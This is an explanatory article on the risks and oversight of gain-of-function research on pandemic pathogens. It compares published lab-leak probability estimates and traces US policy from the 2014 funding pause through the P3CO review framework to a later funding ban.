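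The number of institution-years covered by the NIH records is uncertain because many institutions didn't report anything until they had a serious accident. Klotz got 458 institution-years by counting from each institution's first report, and 812 by assuming that all 58 had been at work since 2004. The infection rate is 2.8% a year with the first count and 1.6% with the second.

Klotz assumed a 15% chance that an escape would lead to a pandemic. The table applies that figure to all four of his infection rates, for 14 institutions over five years. Klotz himself calculated the pandemic risk only for the lowest rate.

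| Records | Escapes per institution-year | At least one escape in five years | Pandemic in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agent, clear cases | 0.25% | 16% | 2.5% |
| Select agent, with doubtful cases | 0.34% | 21% | 3.5% |
| NIH, longer denominator | 1.6% | 68% | 15% |
| NIH, shorter denominator | 2.8% | 87% | 26% |

Klotz couldn't explain the gap between the two sets of records, but suggested that workers may be more careful with select agents, partly because the FBI helps enforce the select agent rules. Of the 13 infections in the NIH records, 4 were latent tuberculosis, which causes no symptoms and isn't contagious. Without them, the NIH rate would still be several times higher than the select agent rate. But they may be a warning sign for flu research, since tuberculosis also spreads through the air.

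Klotz put the chance that an escape causes a pandemic at 15%, an intermediate value between 5% and 40%. The upper part of that range came from a mathematical model of how outbreaks grow or die out, which gave about 10% to 40% for a virus with an R0 of 1.5. The lower part came from Merler and colleagues' figure of 5% to 15%, which Klotz misread as the chance that an escape causes a pandemic. It is the chance that nobody detects the escape. The misreading probably had little effect on the estimate, because 15% is also within the model's range.

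With the lowest infection rate, Klotz's estimate is about a 0.04% chance of a pandemic per institution-year. That is within Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, but the two estimates aren't independent, because both rely on the select agent records and count four of the same infections. If enhanced BSL-3 laboratories are ten times safer than ordinary ones, as Fouchier has suggested, the five-year risk from the whole group falls from 2.5% to about 0.3%.

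To estimate expected deaths, Klotz assumed that a pandemic would infect 15% of the world and kill 2% of those infected, as the 1918 flu did. Such a pandemic would kill 23 million people, and multiplying by the chance of a pandemic gives about 8,700 expected deaths per institution-year. If the virus were only as deadly as seasonal flu, the figure would be 109. He acknowledged that nobody knows whether these viruses would spread among people, and that in the best case an escaped virus would soon die out.

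All these calculations treat every laboratory in the group as equally risky. *Assessing global pandemic risks from emerging infectious diseases* (Tieman, Oliboni and Campos, 2025) instead gives more weight to countries with more high-containment laboratory space, and adjusts for each country's biosafety rules. Its model compares countries but gives no absolute probability of a leak. It assumes that twice the floor area means twice the risk. Its score for biosafety rules depends only on whether the rules exist, because the model had no measure of how well laboratories follow them. Each simulation also starts with 1,000 people already infected, by which point the laboratory has lost its best chance to stop the outbreak.

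### Testing laboratory workers

Finding infected workers before they infect many others can reduce the spread probability. Cohen and colleagues simulated this in March 2026 for a virus resembling early SARS-CoV-2, with an R0 of about 2. Their simulated community had 1,000 people, 20 of whom worked in a BSL-4 laboratory. Each person had eight close contacts on average, though a few had many more. One worker caught the virus, and the simulation ran for 100 days.

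With no routine testing, the infection led to 50 or more cases in 42% of simulations. Testing reduced this, even at once a week:

| Tests per week | Less accurate test, two-day delay before isolation | More accurate test, one-day delay before isolation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 42% |
| One | 30% | 20% |
| Two | 24% | 16% |
| Five | 19% | 12% |

The less accurate test detected at most 50% of infections, and the more accurate one at most 80%. Testing more often made the most difference, and it is also easier for a laboratory than improving the test.

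It would be wrong to use the 42% as the spread probability in the formula, because an outbreak can reach 50 cases without becoming a pandemic. Of the outbreaks that reached 50 cases, about a third were still growing near the end of the 100 days, and the rest had levelled off or were shrinking. The model also can't show whether an outbreak would spread around the world, because it covers a closed community of 1,000 people, where the virus eventually runs out of people to infect. It also left out contact tracing, which could reduce the risk further.

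The simulations suggest that routine testing, which isn't standard at high-containment laboratories, could prevent many outbreaks. Such testing is at least feasible, since Boston University's high-containment research center routinely screened its workers for infections caught in the community during the COVID-19 pandemic, while also doing experiments on the virus. Cohen and colleagues assumed there would be no false alarms, but laboratory infections are so rare that many positive tests would be wrong, and each could send a healthy worker into isolation.

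Cohen and colleagues could estimate how much testing reduces the risk once a worker is infected, but not how many outbreaks it would prevent each year, because nobody has established how often workers catch these viruses. They suggest anonymous blood tests of laboratory workers to find out, since these could reveal past infections that went unnoticed.

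## Why do published estimates differ by a factor of millions?

Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that a laboratory doing this work starts a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% a year. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two H5N1 ferret studies, calculated that his own laboratory would do so less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate is millions of times lower than theirs, although he started from the same US accident records and used the same formula.

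### Fouchier's estimate

Fouchier objected in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, a letter of January 2015, that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used historical accident rates and ignored the precautions in the laboratories that do this work. Staff at his laboratory at Erasmus Medical Center handle the viruses through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets and work with animals in teams of two. All of them are vaccinated against H5N1, and anyone who may have been exposed to the virus takes an antiviral drug and goes into quarantine.

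He began with the infection rate. None of the 11 infections in the select agent records for 2004 to 2010 involved a virus, so he took the rate for viruses to be below 1 in 70,000 worker-years. He then reduced it for three kinds of safeguard:

1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 1 in 10 million per worker-year

The factor of 0.1 accounts for the cabinets, protective equipment, training and work in pairs. Fouchier had no data on how much these measures help, and assumed they cut the risk at least tenfold. The 0.35 is for vaccination, since flu vaccines prevent about 65% of infections in healthy adults, and the 0.2 is for early antiviral treatment, which prevents about 80%. Ten people had access to his laboratory, so he expected less than one infection in a million years.

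For the spread probability, he started from Lipsitch and Inglesby's 5% to 60%. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus. He divided it by another 100 because a worker in quarantine would expose at most a partner, instead of the usual 100 or so contacts. Finally he halved it, because the altered viruses spread less well between ferrets than human flu viruses do. This left a spread probability of 0.00025% to 0.003%. At the upper end,

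1 in 1,000,000 × 0.003% = 3 in 100 billion per laboratory-year,

or one event in 33 billion years.

Fouchier's result is comparable with Lipsitch and Inglesby's, because the 5% to 60% he started from is the chance of uncontrolled spread. He called this event "onward transmission", which sounds like one worker infecting one other person. His units are also easy to confuse, because he gave the final probability per worker and the waiting time per laboratory. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* gives 0.0000000003% a year as his estimate for a laboratory, but that is his figure for one worker. His figure for a laboratory is ten times higher.

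With the units matched, one can trace the whole gap:

| Fouchier's change | Lowers the estimate by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections (fewer than 1, instead of 4) | 4 |
| Counts 10 workers, instead of the US average of 34 per registered laboratory | 3.4 |
| Safer containment and working practices | 10 |
| Vaccination | 2.9 |
| Antiviral treatment | 5 |
| Infected worker gives off less virus | 100 |
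| Quarantine | 100 |
| Virus is less contagious | 2 |
| **All together** | **about 40 million** |

Without the two factors of 100, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 4,000. Fouchier based the reduction in virus on studies of vaccinated or treated people and animals, but he had no measurements from infected laboratory workers. For quarantine, he assumed that the chance of spread falls in proportion to the number of contacts.

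### Do the safeguards fail independently?

Lipsitch and Inglesby replied the same day, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, that if an event hasn't happened in *n* years of observation, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, not 1/*n*. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that upper limit is about 0.15% a year, close to the 0.2% they had used themselves. The lack of viral infections in the US records is therefore weak evidence that Fouchier's infection rate is lower. They also knew of no evidence that laboratories working on viruses have fewer accidents than those working on bacteria.

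A more serious problem is that Fouchier multiplied the reductions together, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Antiviral treatment and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. Suppose each cuts the risk 100-fold when used. Multiplying the two gives a 10,000-fold reduction. But if workers miss one exposure in ten, neither safeguard is used for those exposures, so about a tenth of the risk remains and the combined reduction is only about tenfold. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review which found that investigators couldn't identify a direct cause for most laboratory-acquired infections, so unnoticed exposures may be common.

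Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that even when a laboratory notices an exposure and acts quickly, vaccination and antivirals would make an infected worker only 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protection twice. Many workers in the US records had already had vaccines or prompt treatment, so some of the recorded infections occurred despite those defenses.

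None of the safeguards at Erasmus would help if a virus left the building by mistake. In 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed three accidents in which staff had moved dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was safe. One involved a flu sample that nobody knew contained H5N1. Fouchier later pointed out that these accidents infected nobody. But for infections to occur only once in a million years, mistakes of this kind would have to almost never happen.

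The reduction for ferret-adapted viruses is the smallest in the table, and Fouchier can't apply it to the risk without also discounting the benefit of the research. He had once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the studies were supposed to show whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked readers to suppose that only a quarter of the viruses that spread between ferrets are dangerous to people. The risk would then fall to a quarter, but health officials who used the results to identify threatening strains in nature would pursue the wrong strain at least three times out of four.

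Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a risk assessment should give some credit for extra precautions, and left it to impartial assessors to decide how much. If we keep Fouchier's factor of 10 for safer containment, use Lipsitch and Inglesby's factor of 5 to 8 for vaccination and antivirals, and drop Fouchier's other reductions, the chance of a pandemic is between about 1 in 800,000 and 1 in 50,000 per laboratory-year. A very careful laboratory could plausibly be 50 to 80 times safer than Lipsitch and Inglesby originally estimated, but it is hard to see how it could be 40 million times safer.

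### One laboratory or all of them?

Fouchier's estimate is for one laboratory with unusually strict precautions. If 29 of 30 laboratories doing this work matched his estimated infection rate, but the other had the ordinary rate of 0.2% a year, that one laboratory would account for almost 99% of the infections. A low risk at the safest laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the total risk is low. Fouchier partly accepted this, since he supported restarting the research only in laboratories with comparable precautions.

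Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, granted him the infection rate and applied it to 30 laboratories over ten years. The chance of at least one infection is then

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^300 ≈ 0.03%.

Klotz assumed a 10% chance that such an infection leads to a pandemic, which would infect 20% of the world and kill 10% of those infected, or 140 million people. This gives 4,200 expected deaths over the decade, or 14 per laboratory per year. He wrote that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects that might kill 14 people a year.

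Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, objected that just over a handful of laboratories had done this work, all with rigorous precautions, and that no flu pandemic on record had been as bad as the one Klotz described. The number of laboratories affects the figure of 4,200 deaths but not the figure of 14, which is per laboratory. Fouchier's more important objection was to the spread probability. Klotz accepted Fouchier's infection rate but used a spread probability of 10%, an intermediate value from published ranges, and Fouchier complained that he hadn't justified setting aside the reductions for the precautions at Erasmus. With Fouchier's highest spread probability, the 14 expected deaths a year fall to about 0.004. A very low infection rate therefore isn't enough to make the work safe unless the spread probability is also very low,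 and Fouchier's evidence is weakest for the spread probability.

Part of the exchange was a misunderstanding. To show what Fouchier's waiting time meant, Klotz calculated that a laboratory with a one-in-a-million chance of infection each year has a 63% chance of at least one infection in a million years. Fouchier thought Klotz was assuming that the experiments would go on for a million years, and Klotz later wrote that Fouchier hadn't understood the method.

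Fouchier conceded to his critics that his factor of 10 for safer containment needed further analysis. He also conceded that vaccines weren't readily available for some bird flu viruses, which he thought would increase the risk modestly. Finally, he accepted that biosafety measures couldn't stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out, though he said his laboratory had security measures against this.

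### The Gryphon study

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm in Maryland, $1.1 million for a larger study of the same questions, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The NSABB advised on the study's design, according to the board's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain of Function Research* (2016). Rocco Casagrande, who led the study, presented the results to the board in January 2016. The report is 1,021 pages long.

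*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande 2016) followed the same steps as the earlier estimates, from infection to spread to deaths. Casagrande's team estimated the chance of an infection using fault trees, which set out the combinations of mistakes and breakdowns that could let a virus escape. They interviewed laboratory staff about details such as how often they do ferret experiments and how many animals they infect. Then they simulated the outbreaks, with and without public health measures. One of the models was detailed enough to include the amount of air a duck breathes in a minute.

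The team mainly compared altered viruses with natural ones, which avoids some of the problems with the other estimates. If laboratory workers drop tubes ten times more often than the team assumed, the risks from the natural and the altered virus both rise tenfold, and the ratio between them stays the same. But a government can't learn from the ratio how large either risk is.

Most changes to a virus changed the risk less than critics might expect. Past pandemic strains already spread so well that making them more contagious added little risk. Natural strains of bird flu spread too poorly among people to cause a pandemic, so making them more transmissible increased the risk substantially, and no other change to bird flu increased it. Making SARS or MERS more contagious would also increase the risk substantially, but there was then no animal model for such experiments.

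Casagrande used the natural 1918 flu virus as a benchmark and found only one combination of traits that would be riskier, a flu virus as contagious as a pandemic strain that killed at least 5% of the people it infected. An altered H5N1 strain would exceed the benchmark if it spread like pandemic flu and kept even a tenth of the 60% fatality ratio among known human cases. The ferret studies may therefore belong to the most dangerous category, but Casagrande thought it impossible to translate a result in ferrets into a rate of spread among people. A virus below the benchmark isn't necessarily safe, since the 1918 flu killed tens of millions.

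The study also covered theft, sabotage and attacks on laboratories. An outbreak spreads in much the same way whether an accident or a crime started it. But secretly infecting a member of the public is much more likely to start an outbreak than infecting a laboratory worker, whose employer is watching for symptoms. Casagrande calculated that such a crime would have to happen only once every 50 to 200 years to be as dangerous as all the accidents. This is a break-even point, not an estimate of how often people will steal viruses. He judged from past incidents that security deserved as much attention as accidents.

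The team assessed the risk of misuse of published results by asking whether anything dangerous remained to be published. They found little remaining risk for influenza, because the methods were already public, but more for coronaviruses. The influenza finding is little comfort, because any harm from publication had already been done.

The team assessed the benefits only qualitatively. They collected every argument for and against the research, contacted the people who had made them, and interviewed researchers and vaccine developers. They judged whether each benefit was real and whether safer methods could provide it. For coronaviruses, they concluded that some enhancement work was critical for developing animal models of disease and testing the safety of certain vaccines, but that other methods could also help develop new treatments. They didn't estimate how many lives any of this would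 save, so nobody could subtract the expected deaths from the expected benefits, even with a perfect estimate of the risk.

### What Gryphon's figures imply

The report did include some absolute figures, and readers have drawn different numbers from them. Undark reports that Gryphon expected one accidental infection from US influenza and coronavirus laboratories every 3 to 8.5 years, with about a 1 in 250 chance that it would lead to a pandemic. Together these figures imply a yearly pandemic risk of about 0.05% to 0.13% from all those laboratories combined. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses the same report to put the yearly risk from accidents in US research on potential pandemic pathogens at 0.002% to 0.1%, then doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse.

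Klotz got a much lower number from the draft chapter on accidents. In *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2016), he calculated a pandemic risk of 1.8 in 100,000 for ten laboratories working for ten years on bird flu viruses adapted to spread between mammals, or about 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year. This is hundreds to thousands of times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range and about 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's estimate.

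These figures measure different things. At Klotz's rate, it would take about 2,800 laboratories to produce even a 0.05% yearly risk, and far fewer than that do enhancement research. The national figure that Undark reports apparently includes a lot of work with ordinary flu viruses and coronaviruses, so quoting it as the risk from pathogen enhancement research alone would be a mistake.

NIH had asked for an absolute estimate, but Gryphon didn't trust the one it could produce. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that human error dominated the risk and that they had almost no data on it. In their model, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. They found only one source with error rates measured in biological laboratories, a study of veterinary technicians in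 Minnesota who had been bitten by animals. They borrowed most of the other rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. The large role of human error is also a reason to doubt Fouchier's estimate, which includes no separate allowance for people failing to follow the procedures.

### Should anyone put a number on it?

Some experts doubt that these calculations are worth doing. Daniel Rozell, who studies science policy and risk at Stony Brook University, told Undark that people often miss how many assumptions the calculations involve, and that reasonable, well-informed people can reach entirely different results from the same data. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist and risk analyst who advised the NSABB, doubted from the start that anyone had the numbers for a formal analysis. He thought Gryphon had been conscientious, but its report was so long and complex that outsiders couldn't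 really check it. Casagrande agreed that the report was complex, and compared it to the Bible because people on any side could find a passage to support them.

A bad estimate can also do harm by making a decision look more scientific than it was. Rozell wondered whether the whole analysis had been done for show, since the government ended up with a process much like the one it had started with.

But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to fund the work. Suppose it expects a laboratory's research to save 10 lives a year, and thinks an escaped virus would kill 20 million people. Counting only lives, it should fund the laboratory only if the yearly chance of a pandemic is below

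10 / 20,000,000 = 1 in 2 million.

Officials who approve the funding on these grounds are betting that the risk is below that level, even if they never write the number down. Leaving it out makes the bet harder for anyone else to question. Fouchier's estimate is far below that level, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's is at least 200 times above it.

According to Ritterson and Casagrande, the lack of absolute numbers hurt the policy debate. People kept returning to the question of how much risk was acceptable, and couldn't compare the research's risks with those of other industries. Klotz thinks the existing data are good enough for an estimate, and that even a small chance of a pandemic is reason to worry.

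Millett and Snyder-Beattie add that uncertainty about a very small risk is usually a reason for more concern, because the true risk can't be much lower than a best guess near zero but could be much higher. Lipsitch and Inglesby had made a related argument against Fouchier, borrowing from the philosopher Toby Ord and colleagues. They argued that when a calculation gives a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may matter more than the result. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning fails and the true risk is 0.01% a year. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, about 3,000 times his estimate.

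The lack of good data is a reason to distrust any single figure, but not to treat the risk as zero. Fouchier's figure deserves the most distrust, because an estimate that small needs far better evidence than he had. Casagrande's team has since begun to collect better data by watching people work in real and simulated settings and recording how often they spill things or forget to wash their hands. Casagrande told Undark that such studies can't easily capture the worst mistakes, such as a worker ignoring an order not to travel after a possible exposure.

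## What did the 2014 funding pause stop, and what did the 2017 framework approve?

Three accidents at US government laboratories came to light within about a month in the summer of 2014. In June, CDC staff sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, thinking they had killed them, and may have exposed dozens of workers. On 1 July, researchers found six vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on the NIH campus. Soon afterwards, news broke that the CDC had shipped out the flu sample containing H5N1. The CDC's director said the incidents "raise serious and troubling questions", according to Undark.

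None of the accidents involved pathogen enhancement, according to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016). They mattered to the debate because supporters of the research relied on the precautions at well-run laboratories, and the CDC's were supposed to be among the best.

That July, Lipsitch helped organize a meeting of about 20 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted to call for a moratorium on the experiments, while others thought this was too hostile to research. They settled on a statement asking for a risk-benefit assessment, and hundreds of scientists signed it. Hundreds also signed a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards.

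### The pause of October 2014

On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government announced a halt to new funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS (a disease related to SARS) viruses (U.S. Government, 2014). The halt applied to projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make these viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which officials hoped to do in less than a year but which took three years and two months.

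The pause covered all influenza viruses, including mild ones. But it left a lot of research alone, as the U.S. Government (2014) explained in a list of questions and answers that November:

- work on any other pathogen, such as Ebola
- tests on natural strains, unless scientists could expect the tests to enhance them
- flu surveillance, unless it involved altering samples in ways that enhanced the virus
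- experiments with isolated genes that produced no virus able to replicate
- computer modelling.

How binding the pause was depended on who funded the work and how. The government stopped work under its own contracts, but only asked grant-funded scientists to stop experiments already under way. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) also ruled out "continuation funding", so a scientist who carried on couldn't count on the next installment. The pause was purely voluntary for laboratories with private or foreign money.

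The head of a funding agency could also grant an exception by determining in writing that the research was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. NIH at first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover, and the count later rose to 21. *NIH Resumes MERS, Flu Studies* (Root, 2014) reported that NIH had let some MERS and flu studies resume by late December 2014. NIH director Francis Collins later said that 10 of the 21 projects eventually received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

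The pause didn't necessarily end the remaining 11 projects either. NIH could redirect a grant to experiments the pause didn't cover, and did so for at least two projects.

The pause also stopped some research it wasn't meant to stop. Christopher Brooke, a virologist at the University of Illinois, told Undark that NIH held up his grant for a few months even though he worked with a low-risk flu strain. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to halt all his laboratory work on seasonal flu, and suspected reviewers had misunderstood the work. Ryan Ritterson, who worked on the Gryphon study, told the NSABB that many researchers had stopped work because they weren't sure whether the pause applied to them. Nobody seems to have measured how much research this delayed.

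### From the pause to a new policy

The government asked the NSABB to evaluate the risks and benefits and recommend a policy. It also asked for methods for the "objective and rigorous assessment" of individual experiments. NSABB's *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* (2015) set out how to conduct a risk-benefit study. The board then drew on the Gryphon study, two public meetings at the National Academies, and an ethical analysis by the philosopher Michael Selgelid.

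By May 2016, the board's working group had concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight: research likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent (likely to cause serious illness or death). Existing rules didn't cover all of this subset. The group recommended that a panel of experts from several disciplines review such proposals before the government funded them, and that the government consider overseeing privately funded work too.

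The working group also found that some studies should not be conducted, because their potential benefits didn't justify the risks. It considered listing these studies but instead set out eight principles for judging each proposal, since principles could also apply to experiments that no one had thought of yet. The principles included no numerical limit on the risk.

A member of the public suggested at the May meeting that applicants should have to obtain an independent risk assessment and include its cost in the project's budget. Neither the White House nor the health department later required this.

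The White House science office (OSTP) turned the board's advice into guidance in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. The guidance, *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017), wasn't binding, but an agency could lift its own pause by setting up a review consistent with it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH and the CDC, lifted its pause on 19 December 2017. Its review rules became known as the P3CO framework, short for "Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight".

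Collins described P3CO as "just a way of regularizing the process" and not a particularly significant change, since NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause. Fouchier welcomed the progress and hoped to resubmit proposals for work on H5 and H7 bird flu. Tom Inglesby told CIDRAP, in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, that he would have preferred to see the new reviews working before the pause ended.

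### How P3CO worked

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) applied to any "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that met the board's two conditions and was produced by increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. Unlike the pause, the framework wasn't limited to three groups of viruses. It excluded unaltered natural pathogens, however dangerous, and pathogens modified in the course of surveillance or vaccine development.

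A proposal to NIH went through five steps, which the framework and NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) set out:

1. A panel of scientists judged its merit. If they noticed possible enhancement work, NIH staff made a note of it, but this didn't affect the score.
2. If NIH was considering funding the proposal, its program staff decided whether scientists could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, they had to refer it to HHS.
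3. An HHS group assessed the risks, the benefits and the plan for reducing the risks. Its members were supposed to cover fields such as biosafety, security, law, ethics and public health.
4. The group recommended that NIH fund the project, reject it, or fund it with changes or extra safeguards.
5. NIH made the final decision and reported it to HHS and OSTP.

The HHS group judged each proposal by eight criteria:

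1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential risks are justified when compared with the potential benefits to society.
4. No feasible and equally effective method would answer the same question with less risk.
5. The scientists and their institution can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents.
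6. They will communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding allows the government to manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

A proposal had to meet all eight. If it failed any of them, the group would recommend against funding.

The second criterion looks strange, because it requires the pathogen to be dangerous. Presumably the idea is that making a dangerous virus can teach us about future pandemics only if something like it might cause one. The NSABB's working group had wanted a different test here, and the wording of two other criteria also changed:

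| Subject | NSABB working group, May 2016 | OSTP and HHS, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | Has merit and a high impact on its field | Scientifically sound |
| Pathogen | Could arise by natural processes | Credible source of a future pandemic |
| Results | Broadly shared | Responsibly communicated |

The change to the first criterion made it easier to meet, since plenty of sound research has little impact.

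A limit on the risk would belong in the third criterion, but HHS set no maximum probability of a pandemic and no maximum death toll. Richard Ebright complained that the criterion didn't explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks, though requiring the risks to be justified arguably implies this. The lack of numbers is a bigger problem, because two reviewers could apply the criterion in good faith and disagree about the risk by a factor of millions, if one believed Fouchier's estimate and the other believed Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

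HHS also judged proposals one at a time and set no limit on their combined risk, and P3CO did not require anyone to calculate it. Reviewers could therefore be right that each project's benefits justified its small risk and still approve a large risk in total.

Lipsitch pointed out that the fourth criterion would always be met if the question was whether a particular natural strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, because only the dangerous experiment can answer that with certainty. He doubted that the answer was worth much, because every natural strain is different. A stricter criterion would have required that no safer research could achieve the same public health benefit, even by answering a different question.

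### The four reviews

HHS lists four projects that its group reviewed under P3CO:

| Referred | Project | Result for the enhancement work |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Approved with changes |
| 2018 | Transmission of bird flu viruses in mammals | Approved with changes |
| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centers | Not funded |
| 2024 | Not public | Not funded |

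The two projects from 2018 belonged to Fouchier and Kawaoka, whose ferret studies had started the dispute. Both had passed scientific review in 2013, and NIH had redirected their money to other research during the pause. HHS found the work acceptable with changes meant to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and NIAID wrote those changes into the terms of the awards. HHS decided that no safer method could answer either project's question equally well. NIAID released the money in 2019, and its support for both projects has since ended.

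HHS and GAO give different accounts of the 2019 referral. HHS now says that its review group found the enhancement work unacceptable as proposed. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that the group found the proposal acceptable with additional safeguards, and that NIH funded it only after the scientists switched to methods that didn't involve enhanced pathogens. If GAO is right, NIH was more cautious than the reviewers. In both accounts, NIH didn't fund the enhancement work.

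HHS has published no details of the 2024 proposal because nobody funded it. It is probably the one an anonymous scientist described to Undark. The scientist's team had made a weakened version of the original COVID-19 virus and added mutations found in nature. The mutations made it replicate better and cause more disease in animals, though it still replicated less well than the original. In February 2022, the team asked NIH for money to study why. The team argued that the virus didn't need a P3CO review because it couldn't compete with strains already circulating, but NIH overruled them.

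The team heard in July 2024, 29 months after applying, that HHS had rejected the proposal, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. Because the slow review had reduced the expected benefit, the rejection doesn't show that HHS thought the experiment too dangerous.

P3CO led to two approvals, both for projects that NIH had first funded before the pause. More of the paused projects were funded through exemptions than through P3CO, and the exemptions required urgent need but no comparison of risks with benefits.

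### Were there too few referrals?

The number of referrals, four, may be close to the true number of proposals that met the definition. Only a handful of US laboratories did the riskiest work, and the CDC told GAO that it had received no requests to fund any of it.

HHS saw only the proposals that funding agencies chose to refer, and it never defined "reasonably anticipated". GAO warned that officials could interpret the phrase differently, and recommended that HHS develop a standard. How likely an enhancement must be to count as anticipated matters a lot, because a scientist may expect a mutation to weaken a virus and find that it does the opposite.

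The definition of a potential pandemic pathogen may also have been too narrow. The Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* reports that the NSABB warned in a 2023 draft that focusing on pathogens that are both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could lead officials to overlook some research. A virus that infected 2 billion people and killed 0.5% of them would cause 10 million deaths, yet an official might not consider it highly virulent.

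Inglesby's main worry was the exemption for surveillance, because a new strain is just as dangerous whatever the reason for making it. The 2014 pause had exempted surveillance only if it didn't involve enhancing a virus, but P3CO didn't count a pathogen as enhanced if the enhancement happened during surveillance. The exemption may have mattered little in practice, since ordinary surveillance consists of collecting and sequencing samples, which doesn't alter them. NIAID also referred the 2019 project for review even though the network had "surveillance" in its name. The exemption for vaccines covered work such as creating the fast-growing strains that manufacturers need. Without it, routine vaccine production might have required a special review.

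### Secrecy and independence

In 2017, OSTP asked agencies to be as open as possible about the projects they funded, but HHS didn't publish the names of its reviewers. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* says GAO recommended that HHS tell researchers, Congress and the public who took part in the reviews and what expertise they had. HHS's summary of the four reviews gives the outcomes and points to public descriptions of the funded projects, but it doesn't estimate how likely an accident was or how much harm one could do. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much risk the review group thought it was accepting when it approved the work in 2018.

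Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of a dangerous experiment might help someone misuse it. In 2020 HHS asked the NSABB how to balance openness against security. Virologists have also faced threats and harassment, and the scientist with the rejected proposal spoke anonymously for fear of a public backlash. These are good reasons to withhold some technical details, and perhaps names, but weaker reasons to withhold the reviewers' fields of expertise or a rough estimate of the risk.

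Another criticism was that NIH judged its own grants. OSTP had encouraged agencies to give oversight to an office that didn't report to the head of the body proposing to fund the research. HHS did this only in part. Its review group sat outside NIH, but NIH decided which proposals to refer, and the group's advice wasn't binding. An NIH institute that wanted a project to go ahead could therefore decide the project didn't need review.

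The known cases don't show NIH abusing this power. It referred the COVID-19 proposal over the scientists' objections, and HHS's list includes no case in which NIH funded enhancement work that the group had rejected. But these are only the cases that NIH referred, so we can't tell from them whether it should have referred others.

Many virologists thought the process was already too strict. The anonymous scientist spent hundreds of hours on the application with no template to follow. Michael Imperiale told Undark that he needed more information to say whether the proposal was research of concern, but that the review had clearly been too slow. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the NSABB, defended the research itself. He called nature "the ultimate bioterrorist" and argued that dangerous strains will evolve anyway, and that scientists need to stay ahead of them.

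P3CO applied only to research that HHS funded. Lipsitch wanted the 2014 moratorium to continue and to cover privately funded research as well, and OSTP had promised to consider extending oversight beyond federal grants. Rejecting a proposal didn't stop a laboratory with other funding, in the United States or abroad, from doing the same work.

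## Why did the United States move to a funding ban, and what does the ban still allow?

Under P3CO, the government could fund the creation of an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen if reviewers thought the risks were justified. In July 2026 it replaced that system with a ban on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" (DGOF) research, without citing a new estimate of the risk. The main change was that the health agencies had new leaders with different beliefs about COVID-19.

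### The 2024 policy

The NSABB warned in 2023 that P3CO's definition could lead officials to overlook dangerous research. In May 2024, OSTP released a new policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the policy covered both research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and "dual-use research of concern", whose results someone could misuse to cause harm. The two had previously had separate rules.

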